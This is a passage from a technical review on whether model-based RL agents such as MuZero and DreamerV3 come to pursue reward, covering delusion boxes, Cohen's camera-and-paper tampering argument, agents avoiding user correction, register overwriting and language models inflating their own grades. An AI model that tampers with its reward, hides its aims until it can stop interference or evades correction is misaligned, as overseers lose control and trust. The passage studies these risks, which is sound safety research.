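If the learned tree were badly wrong, giving MuZero more time to search should eventually hurt its play. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by training an agent with searches of 800 simulations, which take about a tenth of a second, and then allowing it up to ten seconds per move. MuZero kept improving with more time, and across the whole range it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Go, the model's tree was close enough to the real one for Gwern's argument to hold in practice, at least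 along the lines of play that the search examined.

In Atari, agents trained with 50 simulations per move improved only slightly when given up to about 100, and with more than that their scores levelled off and then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the Atari models are less accurate. The agents also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to letting the policy network choose. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned most of what search could add.

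This fits Turner's description of AlphaZero, but search during training had contributed a lot to that policy. In Ms. Pacman, agents trained with more simulations per move learned faster, even though all of them were tested with 50. Six simulations per move were enough to learn an effective policy, although that is too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

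Extra search helps MuZero most in Go, where it has no reward head, and adds little in Atari, where it has one. This fits poorly with the claim that search makes predicted reward MuZero's goal.

### What search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search more carefully. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three simulated control problems. A score of 0% matches the performance of a randomly initialised policy, and 100% matches that of the full agent.

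| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks only one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the targets it learns from | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the test | 100% |

An agent that searched only during training kept about 90% of the full agent's performance. In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, search at test time improved performance by 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a control problem with sparse rewards, benefited strongly from search at test time. Acrobot is a partial exception to the mismatch above, because the agent there both has a reward head and needs the search.

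The result of Turner's test depends on when we apply it. At the moment of choice, most of the agent's performance in most of these tasks comes from the policy network, so by this test the agent is not reward-driven. Over the whole of training, search accounts for much of the difference between 46.7% and 90.3%, and the policy network stores the results of that search, as Gwern's cache does. Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go.

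Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents much larger searches. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's. They then replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removes the errors in the tree and leaves only those in the value and policy networks. The median gain over the ordinary agent was about two points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled, perhaps partly because the simulator reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible.

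Their most surprising result came from switching to breadth-first search, which tries all the actions at each level without consulting the policy network. Any amount of it made performance collapse, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five possible moves, so five steps of this search amount to trying each move once and picking the one with the highest value estimate. That worked much worse than following the policy network without any search. The researchers attribute this to the value network making larger errors about actions the agent rarely takes.

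This is a problem for the idea that the network is only a cache of answers that the search has already worked out. MuZero's value network also outputs numbers for positions that no search has examined, and breadth-first search relies on those numbers just as much. Gwern is right that unlimited search with the true rules would still remove the network's errors. In the limited searches that Hamrick and colleagues ran, the policy network kept the search away from those errors.

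### Searching without the policy network

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, asked directly how closely the learned tree matches the real one. They trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each sequence of actions had exactly one true outcome. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the gap between the real and the predicted total:

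$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

The value network plays no part in this measure, which makes it a test of the dynamics function and reward head alone.

The first test used the actions the agents themselves would take. The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, even though every horizon was within the number of steps for which the model was unrolled in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

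Next they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more predictable, so their training data became less varied.

The researchers also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. An agent can't use such a model to recognize a better policy, so searching more deeply would not help it find one.

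In the final experiment, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search. Where the search would normally stop and use a value estimate, it continued with random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards. They ran this search both with the policy network as a guide and without it, in which case the search initially treated all actions as equally promising.

| Environment | Search guided by the policy network | Search without guidance |
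|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy network alone | Works to some extent, far worse than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy network alone | Fails completely |
| Breakout | No better than the policy network alone | Fails completely |

Of all the systems in this debate, the unguided version comes closest to what Turner said would count as optimising reward. It chooses actions by explicit search alone, with predicted reward as the only criterion. Yet in two of the three environments it was useless at getting real reward. An agent can thus optimise predicted reward thoroughly and still be very poor at optimising the reward signal. Such an agent would also fail Turner's full test, which requires it to be effective.

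Ordinary MuZero did much better than its policy network alone in all three environments, including Breakout. The difference suggests that the value network provides a good part of the benefit that search normally brings there, which again supports Turner's emphasis on the leaves of the search tree.

A bonus for rarely tried actions guides MuZero's search. The bonus is proportional to the probability that the policy network gives each action. Suppose the lamp robot's earlier simulations give repairing the lamp the top score of 1, and none of them has tried the corner, which therefore starts at 0. Ignoring the random noise that MuZero adds during training, we can calculate when the search will first try the corner.

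| Policy network's probability for the corner | Simulations before the search tries it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | about 80 |
| 1% | about 4,800 |

With 50 simulations, the robot's search doesn't reach the corner, where its model predicts a reward of 3, unless the policy network already gives the trip a fairly high probability. He et al. observed this effect in Cart Pole, where the model's errors were smaller on sequences the search tried with the policy network's guidance than on those it tried without it. They conclude that the policy network makes MuZero's planning conservative.

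These were small environments, and the Go results show that a learned model can support much longer searches. He and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusions to agents with other training losses. They suspect that a model trained to reconstruct images might generalise better from little data. Hamrick and colleagues had added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, which made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of their results.

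### An agent that plans only in training

The reply *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with Turner but narrows the thesis to the claim that running a policy trained with current methods need not produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This narrower thesis fits DreamerV3 well because DreamerV3 doesn't search before it acts.

The actor's training is also close to what Turner described, with the reward head in place of the person with the button. Training strengthens whatever led to high outputs from the reward head, but the actor need not represent the reward head, just as the rubbish robot did not need to represent the button. Although the training algorithm maximises predicted return, the trained actor may have a different goal, such as lit lamps.

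In Turner's case, updates followed a button that a person pressed after real events. Here they follow the reward head, which also responds to imagined events, including ones that could never happen. If the lamp robot trained as DreamerV3 does and its actor gave the trip to the corner a 1% chance, imagining that choice a thousand times would produce about ten trips. Each would score 3, compared with 1 for the repair, and would make the trip more likely. MuZero's search would have ignored the corner for thousands of simulations. A Dreamer agent could therefore acquire a lasting habit of going to the corner without wanting reward or ever having received any there.

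An actor might still learn to pursue reward for its own sake. One answer under the question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes how this can happen in model-free training. Two networks learn to choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives reward. The first has no memory. It learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even if someone swaps the levers after training. The second has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many such swaps. After a few failures it switches to the right lever, although its weights no longer change, because it has learned to track where the reward is.

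DreamerV3's actor has a memory too, but that memory takes in images and actions, not rewards. The actor could follow reward in this way only if the images show the reward, as they do when an Atari game displays its score. One could test this by freezing a trained agent's weights, changing which events raise the displayed score, and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes within a game.

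## The reward signal as what the agent wants

An agent that follows a displayed score, whatever raises it, is already close to pursuing the reward signal. Some researchers argue that a capable planner would go further and take control of the signal, as the lamp robot would by overwriting its register and leaving the lamp dark. The argument was first made about idealised agents that no computer could run, and it applies only partly to MuZero and Dreamer because of how they learn about reward.

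### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could edit its own observations. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$, which the box runs on whatever the surroundings send:

$$o_t = d_t(o^{\text{real}}_t)$$

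The agent receives only $o_t$, which includes its reward. To begin with, the program passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. All are variants of AIXI, but they maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Feeds itself those observations |
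| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations rule out | Mostly leaves the box alone |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument is a short calculation. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. By using the box it expects at least $P$ per step. Without the box it expects at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world with no box would pay the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore better once

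$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure it has one, while an agent that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower $P$, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If three faked observations are enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it learns almost nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its true surroundings, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs.

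The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only one number, its reward, so it can still observe the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose that ability. This difference matters in a second version of the problem, in which the surroundings can overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the code either stays intact or becomes a program that always does the same thing and sets its reward to 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

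These conclusions depend on what Ring and Orseau put in the middle column of the table. Their reinforcement-learning agent is defined to seek the reward it receives, and Bill Hibbard later proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead. MuZero's search in Atari adds up the outputs of a reward head. MuZero would use a delusion box only if that head, or the value estimate, gave a high number for doing so, and we can't tell from the definition of AIXI whether training produces such a network.

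### A number on a screen

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) begins with an agent that has to work out its goal from information it receives. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The example assumes that the box solves the usual problem of measuring what we want.

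The agent can explain its past rewards with two hypotheses. The distal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera records. Both fit every reward the agent has received if nothing has ever come between the camera and the box.

To tell the distal and proximal hypotheses apart, the agent has to intervene. If the box shows 0.3 and the agent holds up a sheet of paper with 0.9 on it, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The agent will receive 0.9, because its reward is whatever number the camera passes on. If the agent wants to maximise reward, it now has a reason to control what the camera sees and no further reason to improve the world.

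The full argument has six premises. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do. It understands what information is worth and plans accordingly. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis, and it can test the two hypotheses without giving up much reward. An agent with enough actions to choose from can gain lasting control over the reward. The agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

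### Forming hypotheses about reward

One objection to the first premise is that a program can collect chess rewards superbly just by trying to win at chess, with no idea of where the rewards come from. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks but gives the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to spend its early attempts finding out what counts as success, which requires treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen thinks we would need very strong evidence to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

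Cohen also told Hear This Idea that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, as long as the agent is convinced. The descriptions differ once it is no longer convinced. An agent that only believes reward comes from winning will change its behavior when it gets reward without winning, but an agent that wants to win will revise its belief about reward and keep playing chess, much as a person can correctly predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. The premise about forming hypotheses doesn't establish which kind of agent we have.

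While playing, MuZero and DreamerV3 can test hypotheses about reward only if the images show the reward. Cohen suspects that the same limitation explains some cases of goal misgeneralisation, like the agents in CoinRun that ran past the coin. An agent that considered both hypotheses would try the coin or the end of the level, see which one gave reward, and adjust, but it can't do this if it no longer sees its reward.

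During training, MuZero is closer to an agent that wants reward and merely believes that certain things bring it. If reward starts arriving for something else, the reward loss changes the reward head's predictions, and later searches use the new ones. This happens gradually over many updates, and MuZero doesn't design experiments to speed it up.

### When an experiment pays

Suppose Cohen's agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step by improving the world. It gives the proximal hypothesis a probability $p$. If that hypothesis is right, a sheet of paper with a 1 on it will earn 1 at every step. If it is wrong, the agent wastes a step and earns nothing for it. With $T$ steps left, the agent can either keep working or try the paper once and then use whichever method is better:

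$$\text{keep working: } 0.5\,T \qquad\qquad \text{test first: } p\,T + (1-p)\,0.5\,(T-1)$$

Testing is better when $p > 1/(T+1)$. The proximal hypothesis has to be more than about 17% likely if five steps are left, but only about 0.1% likely if 1,000 are left. This is why Cohen thinks a far-sighted agent would run the experiment, whereas one that cares only about its next few rewards might not.

MuZero's search would not find this plan. Even if its reward head gave each possible reward the right probability, the program would average those rewards before the search used them, so the predicted reward for holding up the paper would be $p$. With $p = 0.01$, the search compares 0.01 per step with 0.5 per step and rejects the paper, no matter how many steps are left. An agent that kept the two hypotheses apart would run the test with 100 steps left, because it would expect to know afterwards which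 one was right. MuZero's search can't account for that learning, because the network's weights stay the same during a search and the dynamics function predicts a single next latent state instead of one for each outcome of the test.

DreamerV3 comes a little closer because its model samples the next code at random. It could imagine some futures in which the paper works and others in which it doesn't, and its actor could learn to try the paper once and then decide whether to use it again. But DreamerV3 would first have to train in many environments, where the paper works in some and not in others, with images that show the result. If it trains in one environment where nobody ever holds up a sheet of paper, its reward head is a single fitted function whose output for the paper depends on how the network happens to generalise.

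Both agents explore partly at random, so they might find by chance a way to alter their reward, which is different from searching for one because the information would be valuable.

Cohen doesn't claim that every advanced agent must plan to learn in this way, and has designed one that doesn't. This pessimistic agent considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome for it. When a plan is unlike anything the agent has seen, some plausible model predicts low reward, so the agent avoids experiments such as the one with the piece of paper. Cohen expects agents to lack this caution unless someone deliberately builds it in. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play is a rough counterpart, though its designers added it for other reasons.

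### The simpler explanation

Cohen accepts that the third premise fails for a program that only plays chess. The theory that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is far simpler than the theory that a computer on Earth simulates chess and reward depends on what the computer records. An agent could reasonably ignore the second theory.

We can put a number on this for agents like AIXI, which divide a theory's initial weight by two for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the proximal hypothesis takes $b$ more bits than the distal one, the test in the example pays only when

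$$T > 2^b$$

With ten extra bits, the test is worthwhile only if more than 1,024 steps remain, and with forty, only if more than a trillion remain. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the number of remaining steps, $T$. MuZero's discount factor of 0.997 gives about 333 steps, so the test would be worthwhile for a difference of up to eight bits.

Cohen answers that an agent with real work to do already needs most of those bits for that work. If its job requires it to understand cameras, computers and wiring, it needs little more to represent the idea that its reward comes from a camera. With a world model pretrained on a broad range of data, the proximal hypothesis would require even fewer additional bits.

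One could try to rule out the proximal hypothesis in advance by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. But the hypothesis still fits the training data with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen suggests that enough interventions like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like someone to find out whether that is practical.

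The closest equivalent of this bias in a neural network is that it learns some things more easily than others. In Atari, a program that doesn't appear on screen computes the agent's reward. MuZero's training doesn't push its latent state to represent that program, because nothing the agent does in ordinary play changes how the program works. DreamerV3's latent state is more likely to represent a visible score, and if DreamerV3 controlled a robot that often saw its own camera in a mirror, the latent state would probably represent the camera too. But it could represent the camera without representing that reward depends on it. The reward head would have to predict a different reward when something covered the lens, and it can learn this reliably only from examples of that or very similar cases.

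### Cheap tests and lasting control

A chess program has perhaps twenty moves to choose from, and it is hard to see how it could use them to investigate the computer it runs on. Cohen replies that an agent in the real world has far more options, and that a brilliant one will usually find an experiment among them that takes little effort. Even a game controller can sometimes be enough. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. To plan this, however, MuZero would need a model that predicts the bug, and nothing in ordinary play would train the model to do so.

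People would probably switch off an agent that they caught holding up sheets of paper. Cohen agrees, and the last two premises address this. An agent maximising reward over many years does better to wait until it can prevent anyone from interfering than to tamper briefly. The skills it would need, such as breaking into computers and misleading people, tend to improve with general ability. An agent might therefore show no sign of pursuing the signal until it could control it. On this view, reward tampering can be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which doing the task and controlling the signal require different behaviour only after training.

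Cohen's proposed remedies make one of the premises false. With a short planning horizon, the reward an agent gives up by experimenting is large relative to what it could gain. Another design seals the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards and ends the episode before the door opens, so that nothing the agent could do outside would increase its reward. Neither of the last two premises holds for ordinary Atari agents, because their actions only move a figure around in a game.

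Cohen also discusses the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution couldn't prepare people for sperm banks before they existed, but a learning algorithm with a model of the world can imagine such novelties and train the policy on them in advance. Cohen expects this to produce policies that follow reward more closely. This describes imagination training fairly, but Dreamer scores its imagined futures with its own reward head. If the head predicts the wrong reward for the sheet of paper, training on imagined paper will make the policy follow that prediction instead of the reward signal.

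### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

The agent with the paper changes the input to its reward function, but an agent could also change the function itself. Everitt and colleagues study this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One switch sets the reward for each rock at +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the switches start out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the switches.

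As with the lamp robot, the agent's behavior depends on which reward function it uses to score the future. An agent that uses whatever setting is in force at each moment sets both switches to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that uses the present setting gains nothing by touching the switches. But if it foresees that the user's correction would change its later behavior, it walks around the user so it can keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that uses the present setting but plans as if that setting will guide all its later actions. This agent leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user, so the designer can still correct it.

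These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function can still tamper with the function's inputs, as the lamp robot can with its photograph. Cohen's sheet of paper is an example of such tampering, so the agent can have a reason to hold up the paper even if it never wants to change its reward function.

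MuZero's search also uses the current reward head and ignores later training, so MuZero resembles the agent that doesn't avoid the user. It has no reason to rewrite its reward head or to prevent its designers from retraining it.

### A head that learns from tampered rewards

In the grid, only the switches and the user can change the reward function. MuZero and DreamerV3 keep retraining their reward heads on whatever reward arrives, which opens another route to tampering. For example, the lamp robot's reward head at first predicts 0 for overwriting the register, so the robot has no reason to do it. Then the robot overwrites the register by accident while exploring, and a reward of 10 goes into its replay buffer.

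Suppose each training update on this event moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 10. After one update, the head predicts 1 for overwriting the register, the same as for repairing the lamp. After two, it predicts 1.9. From then on, the robot's searches favour overwriting the register, because its current reward function, which was supposed to protect against tampering, now gives tampering a higher value than the repair.

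More experience won't correct this, because the robot really does receive 10 each time it overwrites the register, so training confirms the prediction. When the head wrongly predicted a reward of 3 for the corner of the room, by contrast, a visit to the corner was enough to begin lowering the prediction. In a robot trained like DreamerV3, the actor can also practise overwriting the register many times in imagination after doing it once by accident in reality.

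This still doesn't show that the robot wants a high number in the register. The head may have learned to respond to the number, to the sight of the open control panel, or to the movement of the robot's arm. What it learned depends on how training assigns credit among the things present when the 10 arrived. We could find out by moving the register to another panel and letting the robot see where it went.

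A robot that foresaw the retraining might avoid the register, because its present reward head gives a low score to a future spent there with the lamp dark. The same foresight would give it a reason to resist legitimate corrections. Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, point out that if learning changes the utility function of an agent of this kind, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. MuZero's search lacks this foresight, so the agent is easier to correct but has no reason to avoid experiences that would corrupt its reward head.

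The designer could freeze the reward head before the robot gets near the register, but the head takes a latent state as input. If the encoder keeps learning, the same vector may come to represent a different situation. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem for any reward function that takes an agent's internal beliefs as input. Freezing the encoder too would avoid the problem, but then the robot couldn't learn new distinctions.

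They also discuss agents that treat incoming rewards as evidence about what the designer intended. Such a robot could conclude that a reward of 10 for a dark lamp is a fault. But the robot never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to that reward, including what the evidence looks like after tampering. If the designer gets this wrong, the robot may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

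Dreamer 4 avoids the problem for now because its rewards come from events in fixed recordings of human players, which the agent can't alter. If its designers add data from the agent's own play, whether the agent can influence its rewards will depend on the reward source they choose.

### Experiments with a way to cheat

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its needs directly. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and can grow over time. The agent gets reward for reducing the sum of their squares, and up to 1 more for completing a task. In the first environment, the task is to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An extra action sets all three needs to zero.

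The sum of squares starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and can't fall below zero, so rewards for reducing it total at most 0.75 in an episode, however often the agent uses the extra action. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second environment, they learned the task in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

These agents weren't maximising reward, so it would be too quick to conclude that they came to want the signal more than the task. On 200 layouts of each environment, Metoyer found routes that used the extra action once or twice, completed the task and earned at least 1.46 in total. The trained agents' choices stayed close to random. They had learned with PPO, a model-free policy-gradient method, and the easy reward seems to have kept them from learning anything else. In the first environment, a penalty of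 0.1 for each use of the extra action restored success in every run.

Metoyer also calculated the optimal policy for a simplified grid, using its known rules. The policy used the extra action once when needs grew slowly and twice when they grew faster, then went to the goal. Tampering added only 0.012 or 0.048 to its total reward. A planner with a correct model would therefore tamper when that increased its reward, and would still do the task because the task also increased its reward.

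*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studied two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, that answered questions or wrote summaries and then graded their own work. When the grade was the reward, the Llama model's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

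Some of the inflated grading was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 when they had no effect on reward and by 0.92 when they determined it. The Mistral model still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting trained both models with REINFORCE, another model-free method.

Metoyer also mentions an experiment by Osei in which a deep Q-network, again model-free, learned to get nearly the maximum reward from a cheap sensor without ever achieving the real objective. Model-free learners have to try the extra action or the inflated grade before training can strengthen it. If the case for reward-seeking planners is right, though, such a planner could choose to tamper before it had ever received a reward for it.

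Metoyer's environments would suit a test of that prediction because the agents can observe their own needs. DreamerV3 could learn from ordinary play that reward arrives when its needs fall, and from recordings with the rewards removed that the extra action reduces those needs. The researchers could then train its actor in imagination and see whether the agent uses the extra action at the first real opportunity.

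## Features of the world as what the agent wants

A planner in Metoyer's environments that wanted to open doors could learn exactly what the extra action does and still not take it. There are two arguments that agents with learned models can have such goals. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed designing agents that evaluate the state of the world as they model it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that training on reward tends to produce goals about the world even though nobody specifies them.

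### Utility computed on a model

Most of Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they maximise some function of their observations, which the box controls. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, splits the calculation into two steps. The agent infers a model of its surroundings from everything it has done and observed, and then computes utility from the state of that model. It usually can't be sure what the state is, so it averages over the possibilities:

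$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the model that best explains it, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states. If the lamp robot worked this way and was 70% confident that the lamp was lit, it would assign a utility of 0.7. Holding a photograph in front of the camera wouldn't raise the utility. The history includes the robot's own movement, so under a good model the bright image is no evidence that the lamp is lit.

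In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, a hidden variable takes a new random value, on or off, every four steps. We can picture it as a signal light that the agent watches on a screen. At each step the agent guesses whether the light will be on at the next step, and a correct guess has a utility of 1. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it put any picture on the screen.

An agent that watches the light always guesses correctly on three steps out of four, and half the time on the other step, when the light changes at random. Its average utility is $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it keeps its own picture on the screen instead, it loses track of the light and is right only half the time. An agent that only had to match the screen could display whatever it had just guessed and be right every time.

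| What the guess has to match | Screen left alone | Own picture on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The light | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The screen | 0.875 | 1 |

For this to work, the agent's model must represent the light separately from the screen. Hibbard's agent learns to do this during a training period. It puts up a false picture for a step or two, removes it, and finds that the old value comes back, so something other than the screen must have stored that value. The agent switches to the utility function that depends on the light only after training.

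However, the agent needs only one look, just after each change, and a false picture on the other three steps would do it no harm. Hibbard similarly points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. The design removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but gives it a motive to observe only while it has something useful to find out.

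In the other example, the agent's goal concerns a variable that never appears on the screen, and the agent has to infer it from two that do. The pattern linking them has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so old observations gradually become unreliable. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model won't use the box in this case. He presents both cases as examples and doesn't claim a proof for any broad class of agents.

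### What the reward head lacks

A designer using this method has to state the goal before the model exists. Hibbard suggests starting with a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", together with a name, an address and some pictures. An algorithm then searches the learned model for whatever matches. Hibbard assumes such an algorithm exists, and accepts that the agent may fail if nothing matches. To write the specification, the designer must already know something about the environment, which is easy for chess and possible for the physical world.

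MuZero and Dreamer have half of this design. They evaluate predicted latent states, so a search need not prefer a future just because the agent would receive more reward in it. But the reward head is trained on the rewards the agent received, not given a specification. If those rewards never differed between a lamp and a photograph of one, the designer's preference for the lamp has had no effect on the head.

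If the lamp robot accidentally overwrites its register once, the reward it receives retrains its reward head. If it had a utility function of Hibbard's kind instead, it would treat the accident as another observation and still value a dark lamp at 0.

A correct specification doesn't help much if the model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Human values are also hard to specify. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no set of rules describes them adequately and that an AI should learn them statistically from people. This reintroduces the tampering problem, because the agent could change the people it learns from. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If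 those values date from before the agent acted, it gains nothing by changing people afterwards.

### Desires edited by prediction errors

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, written in 2021, Byrnes describes an agent as a planner with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. In MuZero's case, the desires are the reward head and the value network, and the demon is the training algorithm. The demon understands nothing about the world. It has access only to the reward that arrived and the reward that the agent expected, and it responds to the difference:

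$$\delta = r - \hat r$$

The demon makes whatever the agent was representing at the time more desirable if $\delta$ is positive and less desirable if it is negative. Byrnes says the planner and the demon together form a system that maximises reward. The planner alone pursues whatever the demon has so far made desirable. The planner's model is full of things like food, friends and lamps, so the demon tends to give these the credit.

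Byrnes calls this design "just awful" but expects people to use it because it solves a practical problem. The items in a learned world model are unlabelled, so a designer can't directly write a goal in terms of them. The demon finds the relevant items by trial and error, whereas Hibbard's method needs an algorithm that can recognise them from a description.

The reward signal could be one of those items if the agent's model represents it. Byrnes discusses three factors that affect whether the agent comes to want it.

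Timing is one reason an agent might come to want features of the world rather than the reward signal. If training gives credit mainly to what the agent was representing just before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much credit. The strength of this argument depends on the agent's design. MuZero's reward head takes the action and the latent state from before the reward. DreamerV3's reward head takes a latent state computed from the image that arrives with the reward, so if the score on the screen rises at that moment, the head can learn to use the score.

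Byrnes uses "finders keepers" to mean that once something predicts reward accurately, no prediction errors remain to change what the agent values. For example, a child learns that eating candy is good, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany it. That knowledge alone doesn't make the signals appealing, because candy already accounts for the reward. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

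We can calculate how it would work in the lamp robot. Suppose the reward head is a weighted sum of two things in the latent state, $x_L$, which is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if not, and $x_R$, the number in the register:

$$\hat r = w_L x_L + w_R x_R$$

In ordinary work the lamp feature $x_L$ and the register feature $x_R$ are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. The robot's final weights depend on which feature it could represent first, because both weights start at zero and each error changes the weights of the features present at the time. Repairing the lamp gives $x_L = x_R = 1$, while overwriting the register with a 10 gives $x_L = 0$ and $x_R = 10$.

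| What the robot represents first | $w_L$ | $w_R$ | Prediction for repairing | Prediction for overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both at the same time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| The register | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A robot that learned about the lamp first leaves the register alone, even after it learns what the register does. A robot that learned about both at once would overwrite the register the first time its search included that action, even though it had never been rewarded for it. Both robots predicted rewards perfectly during training.

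Finders keepers is probably weaker in MuZero than in this calculation, because MuZero's loss includes a penalty on the squares of the network's weights. Two weights of 0.5 predict ordinary rewards as well as weights of 1 and 0, but their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. In the two-weight example, the penalty would therefore slowly move a robot from the top row of the table to the middle one. Deep networks don't divide credit so neatly, but an early lead for the lamp may not last.

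The last consideration is a possible bias towards predictors that are simple functions of sensory input. Byrnes bases this on a comparison between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, and admits to being confused about how it works. For the lamp robot, such a bias would favour the image of a lit lamp over the lamp itself. It would count against the register if the robot had to understand its own wiring to represent it, but would favour the register if a display showed the number.

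Byrnes concludes that an agent of this kind may well want reward to some extent, the way people want to feel good, but will probably want other things too. It might or might not try to take a remote control that delivers its reward. Byrnes still thinks it's a bad idea to control a robot with such a remote.

### What Byrnes has written since

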